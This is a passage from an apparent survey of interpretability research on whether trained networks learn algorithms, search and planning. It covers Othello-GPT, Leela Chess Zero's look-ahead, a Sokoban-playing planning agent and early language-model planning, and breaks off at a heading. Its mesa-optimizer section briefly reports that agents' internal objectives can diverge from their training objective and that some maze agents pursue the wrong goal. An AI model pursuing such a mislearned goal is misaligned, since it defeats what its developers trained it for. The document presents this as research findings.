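Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves more than 99% of the time, and probes could recover the board from its activations. Simple linear probes at first had error rates above 20% because they were trained to classify each piece as black or white. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe how later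 researchers instead trained probes to classify whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99% accuracy, and changing the activations along those directions changed the network's predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* found similar board representations in seven other language models trained on the game.

The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the network tracks the board with many separate rules, whereas a program would usually keep one board and update it with the same few lines of code after every move. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right but not always, and later layers can correct its mistakes. It doesn't apply one row down, so the network would need another rule there.

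Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while deleting the neurons reduced it severely.

In a more specific test, researchers ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Away from the center of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern applied, compared with 8% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. These neurons clearly contribute to the model's prediction, but the probability often stayed above that threshold without them, so other mechanisms must contribute too.

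*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes how attention layers copy the color of each piece from earlier moves. This copying works the same way across the board, so it is more like a general procedure than the A4 rule. The post also disproves a theory about how the network computes which pieces flip, and suggests that this might be mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics account. About half of layer 5 also can't be described well by a short rule. OthelloGPT is probably better described as many local rules plus some shared machinery than as a single algorithm or a pure bag of heuristics.

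The program's method is hard to implement in a transformer. Othello-GPT finishes computing the board for move 20 in its middle layers, but the early layers that process move 21 don't have access to that result and have to start from less complete information from earlier layers. One commenter on the heuristics post suggested that local rules, with attention to collect information across moves, may be close to the best such a network can do. If so, the rules are better evidence about the limits of transformers than about a general tendency of training to produce heuristics.

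### Good predictions without the underlying law

A network can predict its training data very well without having learned the law that generated it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it was accurate even on new systems. They then retrained it briefly on a small set of gravitational forces. If it had learned Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces accurately. Instead, its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

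The simulation omitted the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse around its sun. Kepler could describe such orbits without any concept of force, and the training task required nothing more. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces did not emerge even with 20 billion training tokens.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, retrained a network on a few labeled games, and checked how it labeled others. Two games that reach the same board by different moves should get the same label. The networks tended to group games by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed.

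This result and the probes that recover the whole board can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Next-move prediction rewards a network for making the legal moves prominent in its representations, and a network retrained on a few new examples may rely on whatever is most prominent. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network. It represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but it also contains an accurate map and uses it. The retraining results are better evidence of how a network will extend what it has learned than of what it contains.

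### Can a bag of heuristics search?

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* takes findings like those on arithmetic and Othello as a guide to networks in general. Its central claim, *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, is that we can usefully model all of a network's computation as combinations of simple, local functions. Commenters objected that one can break any computation into simple functions, so the claim is almost impossible to refute. We can understand every logic gate in a computer without knowing whether the computer is running a chess engine or a spreadsheet. The post accepts that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable.

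The path networks illustrate the problem. Each node adds a neighboring node's set to its own, a step as simple and local as any Othello rule, but many such merges together amount to a search. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a related case in a transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions that include wrong guesses and backtracking. The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles. The researchers found separate components that each check a local constraint, and patching confirmed that the network uses the representations they read. A solver that backtracks needs checks like these to detect when a guess has failed.

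One useful test of whether a network has learned an algorithm or a bag of heuristics is whether a short description generates all its rules and would still work on a bigger problem. The rule "add the set of a node you can reach" covers every node in every graph, though longer paths need more layers. Othello-GPT's A4 rule covers only three squares of one row, and Llama3-8B's neuron for results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with results from 1,150 to 1,180. By this test, the networks that Brinkmann and Saparov studied learned algorithms, Llama3-8B mostly didn't, and Othello-GPT is somewhere in between.

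The way the tasks label things probably explains much of this. In the path tasks, node 7 can be anywhere in the next graph, so a rule specific to node 7 doesn't help, and the model retains only rules that apply to any node. In Othello and arithmetic, A4 is always the same square and 158 is always the same number, so rules about them stay useful, and the model can learn as many as it has room for.

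Problem size also affects whether a network learns heuristics or an algorithm. There are only about half a million additions in which both numbers and their sum are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and overlapping patterns can cover most of them. Patterns no longer suffice when the cases are too numerous and too different, as in the earlier argument about diverse tasks. But a large problem doesn't guarantee that a network will learn an algorithm. In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, bigger graphs made heuristics less adequate but also made search harder to learn. As a result, many networks learned neither adequate heuristics nor search.

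A network's depth limits how far a learned algorithm can go in one pass, and the network may switch methods at that limit. Brinkmann and colleagues' network works backward from the goal when the goal is close, but relies partly on heuristic guesses when it is far away. Whether a test finds an algorithm or mostly heuristics therefore depends on the path lengths it includes.

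## Look-ahead in a chess network

The path-finding networks in the last section solved small problems that researchers had designed to be easy to analyze. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program built to win games. Nobody has traced its neural network's whole computation, but people know what search looks like in chess, and Leela normally runs a separate search program that uses the network. Researchers can switch that search off and study what the network does on its own.

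### A network trained to predict a search

The full program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The network guides it with two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In each round, the search walks down the tree, and at each position it follows the move a with the highest

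$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{T}}{1 + n_a}$$

Qₐ is the average value of the positions found below the move so far, Pₐ is the policy head's probability for it, nₐ is its number of visits so far, and T is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The number c sets the weight of the second term. The search therefore visits a move if the policy head gives it a high probability or if the positions found below it have a high average value. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update Q for every move on the way there. In a real game, the program plays the most visited move.

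*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the policy head is trained to predict how the search divided its visits among moves. If the search spent 600 of 800 visits on a knight move, the target for that move is 75%. The network has to produce this answer in one forward pass, whereas the search evaluated hundreds of positions to get it. Few training setups would favor learned search more, but training rewards the network only for matching the target, regardless of how it does so.

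Most of the studies examine a version with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. It's a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares, and its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Even without the tree search, it plays far better than most amateurs.

### The move after next

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether this network uses future moves to choose the present one. They count each player's turn as a move, so the first move is the network's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates from h4.

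The researchers wanted positions that were hard to solve by simple rules, so they filtered 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess with a much weaker network. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

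For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They chose changes that barely affected the weak network's output, which makes it less likely that a simple feature of the board explains the results. Then they patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

The researchers measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Unsurprisingly, the changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in the late layers. In between, the landing square of the *third* move became important. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect among the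 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 37%.

Next, they investigated how this information reaches the first move. Each attention layer in Leela has 24 heads, which copy information between squares. A head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. They patched the heads one at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that copies from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so the information probably has other routes too.

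Some heads follow the movements of one kind of piece. A rook head, for example, connects squares that a rook could move between. If the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, except back to the square the rook came from. This should hide what the rook would do once it arrived. Such ablations lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little.

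Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations, given the first move's landing square. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation experiments, which test whether Leela uses information, also point to the third move's landing square.

A simpler explanation is that Leela might have learned that certain arrangements of pieces around a king call for a sacrifice. The landing square of the third move is also a square on the present board, which the piece may already be able to reach, so it could be part of such an arrangement. Leela would then need information from that square without representing a sequence of moves. The results are some evidence against a large collection of separate patterns, because one head does the same job for many pairs of squares,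 but they don't rule out a smaller number of flexible patterns.

### What the filter leaves out

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, but that percentage doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead. The filter removed easy puzzles without checking how Leela solved them, and it removed puzzles that Leela failed, where Leela might have been looking ahead along the wrong line. Even before filtering, Lichess puzzles are unusual positions, since each has a single winning move. Jenner and colleagues present the result only as proof that learned look-ahead exists.

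The filter also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% in the original set. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the one special weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the others, so the head may function differently in those positions.

The most important restriction for the question of search is that the opponent's replies were fairly obvious. A chess search has to consider several replies because an attractive move may fail to one of them. When there is only one sensible reply, a program can get the right answer by following a single line. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether Leela compares lines, which is what they would call search.

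### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to puzzles with five and seven moves, counting both players' turns. Probes found the seventh move's landing square slightly more often in Leela than in an untrained network, though their accuracy was low. Patching the fifth move's square had some effect in most kinds of puzzle. The effect was strong when the opponent captured the player's piece on its landing square twice in a row, and almost absent in some other sequences. Seven moves is therefore the furthest look-ahead these experiments found, and only in favorable positions.

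L12H12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move's square. It responds most to one pattern, in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent replies on the same square, and the player then moves somewhere else. It does so whether the pattern occurs at moves one to three or later in the line. That looks more like a reusable procedure than a separate rule for each depth, although it is specific to a particular kind of tactic. When all three moves of a short puzzle landed on different squares, no single head mattered much.

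Cruz also found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the landing square of B's follow-up often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the landing square of A's follow-up often made it more likely to play B. This is the best evidence in these studies that Leela considers more than one line, because B's follow-up affected the choice between the two first moves.

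However, the experiment doesn't show that anything inside the network compares the two lines. Leela's probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score also makes A more likely. Suppose A and B have equal scores and no other move matters. If patching lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, even though A's score hasn't changed. The experiment suggests that each first move gets a score that depends partly on its own follow-up, and that the output layer then picks the move with the higher score.

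*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that BT4, a later and stronger Leela network, also evaluates candidate moves separately. The researchers broke BT4's computation into many simpler features and found the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7.05%. Ablating a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. Part of this separation comes from the design of the policy head, which computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. The overlap also doesn't show whether the features represent future positions or only the current one.

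Lin and colleagues describe a position where BT4 missed a checkmate in one move. It gave the winning queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, the queen move rose to 91.7%. A search that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn. BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so such failures are rare, but its accuracy fell to 89.0% for mate in three and 70.7% for mate in five.

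### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues studied similar failures in the network Jenner and colleagues used. They found the move the network would choose after each layer by switching off the later layers' contributions. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. After applying filters like those in the 2024 study, they had 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

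A middle layer could find the right move by luck, so the look-ahead tests were repeated on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

They also tested whether the correct choice depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. After they zeroed the single weight in L12H12, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% after they zeroed all the head's other weights. So look-ahead was necessary in a substantial minority of these puzzles, and perhaps in more, since the information can take other routes.

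Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they applied a steering vector late in the network to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. They chose the vector and its strength using other positions, and the steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

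This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering with the same vector also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so it did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push toward aggressive moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this and found that the vector for threats worked better than its link with such moves would predict.

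The last layers are also very useful in ordinary play. Removing the final layer lowered the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670 on Elo, the standard chess rating scale. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski found a similar trade-off when they trained a newer Leela network further (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026). A version trained only on puzzles improved most at solving them but lost roughly 260 Elo points in games. A preference for safe moves is probably a good heuristic that is wrong in positions like these.

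In the forgotten puzzles, the value head also missed the win in the original position, giving an average winning chance of 21.6%. Sandmann and colleagues then compared the correct move with the move the network chose by making each on the board and running the network again. After the correct move, the average winning chance rose to 75.6%, and in 97.0% of the puzzles it was higher than after the network's move. The network can therefore recognize the good position once it is on the board, but it doesn't reliably make that evaluation one move earlier.

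An external search makes up for this by running the network on the positions that each move leads to. Sandmann and colleagues let Leela's tree search examine different numbers of positions in the forgotten puzzles. They tried it with the normal policy and with one read off before the last layer:

| Positions examined | Correct with the normal policy | Correct without the last layer's changes |
|---|---|---|
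| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row is true by definition, because a forgotten puzzle is one the network gets wrong. With only eight positions, the search solves more than half of these puzzles.

### How close this comes to search

Leela's policy head scores every legal move, and the network plays the one with the highest score. Its designers therefore built in two parts of a full search, the list of candidates and the choice by score. A network made entirely of heuristics would have both parts too. If Leela searches, it must have learned in training to base those scores on predicted outcomes.

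There is strong evidence that Leela's scores depend on future moves in tactical positions with a forced line. The evidence that they depend on two lines at once is weaker and comes mainly from Cruz's 609 puzzles. If it holds up, Leela does a very narrow kind of search in some positions, scoring a few first moves by their likely follow-ups and picking the best. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

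Researchers have found much less evidence for the other parts of a chess search. When the opponent's reply landed on a square of its own, patching that square never had a significant direct effect, though probes found some information there. The reply may have been too obvious to matter. But none of these studies shows Leela comparing alternative replies, which account for most of the branching in a chess search. The studies also haven't found an internal evaluation of the position at the end of a line. If researchers found one, they could edit it to rate the end of a losing line as good, then test whether Leela became more likely to play the line's first move. They have come closer to an experiment like this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

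Leela's internal computation doesn't replace even a shallow external search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing a move with the same newer Leela network. Taking the policy head's top move solved 93.5% of puzzles. Evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the move with the best value solved 97.2% and raised the network's rating by 92 Elo points. If one forward pass contained a reliable search over the network's own moves, the second method should have added little.

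These experiments provide less evidence about Leela's objective than about its look-ahead. Every game in its training had the same aim, so its moves can't show whether it represents winning as a goal that could be replaced with a different one. The forgotten puzzles suggest that its move scores don't come from a single measure of winning. In 45.6% of these puzzles, the correct line ends in checkmate. Look-ahead seems to add support for that line, but a general preference for safe moves can outweigh that support.

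## Planning in a Sokoban-playing agent

Leela chooses its move in a single forward pass, with no memory for intermediate results. Having such a memory should make a network more likely to learn search. Researchers have studied a network that has one and plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and they understand its algorithm in much more detail than Leela's.

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull boxes. If a box ends up in a corner that isn't a target, it stays there and the level is lost. An agent that pushes each box onto the nearest target as soon as it can will sometimes block its own way to the others.

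### A network without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. "Model-free" means that the designers don't give the agent a model of the game or a planning algorithm. The network takes the level as input and outputs a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the reward still to come. Training makes moves more likely when they lead to more reward than estimated.

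The network is called a DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The version that most later work examines has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a tick. The network also carries memory over from earlier moves.

The network's memory has the same layout as the level. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, forming 32 maps of the level called channels. A layer updates a square's numbers using mainly the numbers for that square and the eight around it. It applies the same weights everywhere on the grid, so a rule it learns for one square works on all of them.

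Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. Their agent did well on all three. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while the next-best network they tried failed four times as often. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% with seven. A version trained on just 10,000 levels had a solve rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, compared with a drop of 33.5 points for a smaller network. Making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level also raised performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

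### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and got a similar result. With six extra thinking steps, it solved an additional 4.7% of levels, and the steps helped most on levels with long solutions. They also made the agent less greedy. When it failed a level that it could solve with the extra steps, it had put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

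The agent sometimes gave itself more time by walking in a small loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the same number of steps as the loop it was about to walk. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it would have made after the loop, for at least 30 steps.

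This suggests that the agent paces to get more computation, but it might use that computation for something other than search. Information in a DRC travels mostly one square per layer, so even a simple rule about two distant squares might take more than one move to apply. Taufeeque and colleagues had some weak evidence against this explanation, including a shortcut in the network that carries a summary of the whole board to every square. They still concluded that they "cannot rule out multi-step heuristics". They also found that the levels where the agent needed more thinking weren't the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. The agent might use an algorithm very unlike A*, or it might not be searching.

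### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside another DRC agent. They counted the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

For the first condition, the researchers trained probes on each square separately. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave the square, if one ever would. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the level itself. Including the neighboring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network seems to store this information square by square. When the researchers drew all the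 predictions on the grid as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also grew over time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that reduces computation because each half covers only part of the distance.

The evidence for evaluation consists mostly of examples. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player's way to another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, until one route changed. Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions happen but not how often.

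A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor. Another target was at the entrance, with a box right beside it. Pushing that box onto the target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. This is what we would expect if the agent built its route backward from the far end and had to reach the entrance before the player moved.

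To test whether the plans influence behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They steered the network by adding the probe's vector for "never" to each square of the short route and its vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. With this change in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels, and in a second set of levels the box took the long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest. The arrows changed too, which suggests that the intervention altered the plan and not just the next move.

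Bush and colleagues also examined the agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The agent benefited more from extra thinking time at checkpoints where probes could decode its plans more accurately. This fits the planning account, but it's weaker evidence than the interventions because many abilities improve together early in training.

### The algorithm on a small level

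Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Interpreting learned search*, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They found channels that correspond to directions. For example, a high value for a square in a "box down" channel means a box on that square will move down next. They call these path channels, because high values on neighboring squares together describe a path.

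The following level is a simplified illustration, with walls around the outside:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | player | | | | |
| B | | box | | wall | |
| C | | | wall | wall | |
| D | | | | target | |

The box has to go down twice and then right twice. If the player pushes it right first, it will be stuck on B3, because walls occupy the squares where the player would have to stand to push it back or up. The network would find the correct route roughly as follows:

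1. It starts paths at the box and the target. Among others, "right" and "down" become active at B2, where the box is, and "right" becomes active at D3, because a box pushed right from there lands on the target.
2. It extends the paths both ways. From the box, "down" spreads to C2 and D2, while "right" spreads to B3. From the target, "right" spreads backward to D2. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that make it turn, but a turn at D2 lets the two halves of the correct route join.
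3. It marks obstacles with negative values. The wall at B4 produces a negative value in the "right" channel.
4. It prunes backward. The weights that spread positive values along a path spread negative ones too, so the value for "right" falls at B3 and then at B2.
5. It lets the stronger path win. Different directions suppress each other on the same square. At B2, "down" now has support from a path that reaches the target, so it pushes "right" toward zero.

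In the real network, these processes overlap and run on every square and for all the boxes at once. Other channels then copy the box's route into a route for the player, add a path from the player to the box, and pick the next move.

Sometimes boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. The long-term channel stores the later move, then transfers it to the short-term channel once the earlier move is over. Together, these channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead.

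Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step by making negative values positive. In one 20-by-20 level, the network normally abandoned a path that ran into a wall and found another. After the change, it kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for cases where a path weakened sharply next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because some negative values in those channels have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions.

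The researchers tested the competition between paths in a level where going down and then right was as good as going right and then down. Normally, one route soon eliminated the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

In the wall experiment, the researchers raised the score of a bad route, and the network adopted it. This is essentially the test of search from the maze example. Nobody has yet run that test on Leela.

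### How much of the network this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. To see which channels carry the plan from one step to the next, they replaced the contents of one group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous position alone, starting with an empty memory. Doing this to the path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Since the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

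They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take:

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box paths and player paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths only | 86.3% |
| Player paths only | 53.2% |

The success rates for the next-move channels are unsurprising, because those channels are close to the output. The result for the box-path channels is more informative, because they describe a whole route. Player paths matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't limit the test to those moments.

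Their account also helped them repair a failure. The network could solve one maze-like level at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. (To run it on grids larger than 10 by 10, the researchers replaced its output layer with a simple probe.) In the two larger versions, the path values faded as they spread, so the two halves of a route never met. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the paths by 1.2 let the network solve the 40-by-40 version. With a factor of 1.4, the paths got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere changed chaotically. The repair is good evidence for the account because the researchers chose which weights to change based on what they thought those weights did.

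Four more training runs with different random starting points produced networks with short-term and long-term path channels and the same kind of path extension. Most also showed the same suppression between directions. So the algorithm isn't specific to one training run, at least for this architecture and game.

Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change the agent's route. Some of the uninterpreted channels seem to matter on harder levels, where they may act as heuristics that strengthen or weaken particular paths.

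### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer has to run a search guided by an objective represented inside it. The Sokoban network has candidates to search among, since it can keep two routes for a box active until it selects one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found "very little evidence in favor of *search*", partly because they couldn't find coexisting plans or a mechanism for choosing between them. The later work found both. However, the candidates are mostly partial routes for individual boxes, and nobody has found the network comparing plans for a whole level.

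The agent also has a partial model of the game. Its weights encode that a pushed box moves to the next square and that walls stop boxes, but unlike a chess program, it doesn't work out the state of the whole board after each planned move. Its planned routes can still affect one another, as in the levels where it initially routed two boxes to the same target.

The strength of a path's signal works something like a value, because it determines which path the network keeps, but it doesn't measure how much reward the path would earn. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose signal was stronger when it reached the target. Each step loses 0.1 points, so the six additional pushes would reduce the reward by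 at least 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

In ordinary levels, the network usually takes short routes, but apparently only because they finish growing first. The base objective penalizes every step, whereas the network's criterion seems to be closer to "take the first strong path that connects a box to a target". This difference is harmless in these levels. The network also estimates future reward, probably by counting the squares on its planned paths. That estimate helps with training but isn't used to choose moves.

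The objective is harder to locate. It seems to be built into the weights that start paths at target squares and stop them there, since no separate component scores finished plans. The network gets the targets' locations from the picture of the level, so it plans toward new ones whenever they move, much like the planner in the maze with the flag. When Bush and colleagues removed the player from some levels, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them later. This suggests that the goal of connecting boxes to targets guides the search even when the agent can't act on the result.

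Whether that counts as an explicitly represented objective depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition. The network represents the desired outcome and chooses routes by whether they reach it, which seems enough for a narrow kind of mesa-optimizer. Its objective concerns how its own actions will affect the world, unlike the error that the regression networks minimized. But nothing here indicates a goal beyond the current puzzle. In the levels that Taufeeque and colleagues used, every target was also a red square, which creates the same ambiguity as the red doors. Ambiguities like this lead some maze agents to pursue the wrong goal.

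In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but on the same slide they describe its ability as "planning-like" and say that it has "sort of a value function". Their paper also calls it a mesa-optimizer, while describing the parts of its algorithm as "analogues" of those in classical planning. The slides define search as picking the best of many plans. The network fits this definition if a few competing routes count as many plans and the first strong connection counts as the best.

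The architecture probably made this algorithm unusually easy to learn. A DRC has a memory laid out like the level, applies the same weights at every square, and repeats its computation before each move, which is almost exactly what growing paths across a grid requires. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the agent solved only 74% of levels instead of 99%. The full DRC architecture may not be necessary, since Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and no memory. But both networks process the level as a grid, and Sokoban has obvious places for a path to start and end.

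## Planning ahead inside a language model's activations

The Sokoban agent stores its plan on a grid that matches the level, so researchers knew where to look for it. A language model generates one token at a time, and nothing in its design reserves a place for words it hasn't generated yet. To test whether it chooses some of those words early, researchers use tasks where they can predict something about a later word. The most popular is the rhyming couplet, because the second line has to end on a particular sound. The model could choose the last word first and build the line toward it, or choose a rhyme only when the line is nearly over.

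### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) split planning into two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation inside the model causes it to produce a particular word or concept at some point after the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept.

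Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". This is forward planning if a representation of "accountant" is already active when the model reads "is", and removing it stops the model from writing "accountant". It is backward planning only if the representation also helps cause "an". A model might also represent "Austin" while it reads "The capital of Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is" next. Using it only later, to write "Austin", would be forward planning alone.

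A probe that predicts future words establishes neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model isn't planning anything.

A model may use early information later without having computed it for that purpose. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features because they will help predict a later token, even though they don't help predict the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token just happen to be useful later too. The researchers trained models so that the computation at each position was optimized only to predict the next token. They concluded that models the size of GPT-2 do little pre-caching, but found that it matters more in larger models.

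*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a related test on Gemma 2, using linear predictors trained on tokens up to five places ahead. These relied more on features that help predict the next token than on pre-cached features. So when a probe can predict a few tokens ahead, those next-token features, or breadcrumbs, are often enough to explain it.

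### Reading the next paragraph

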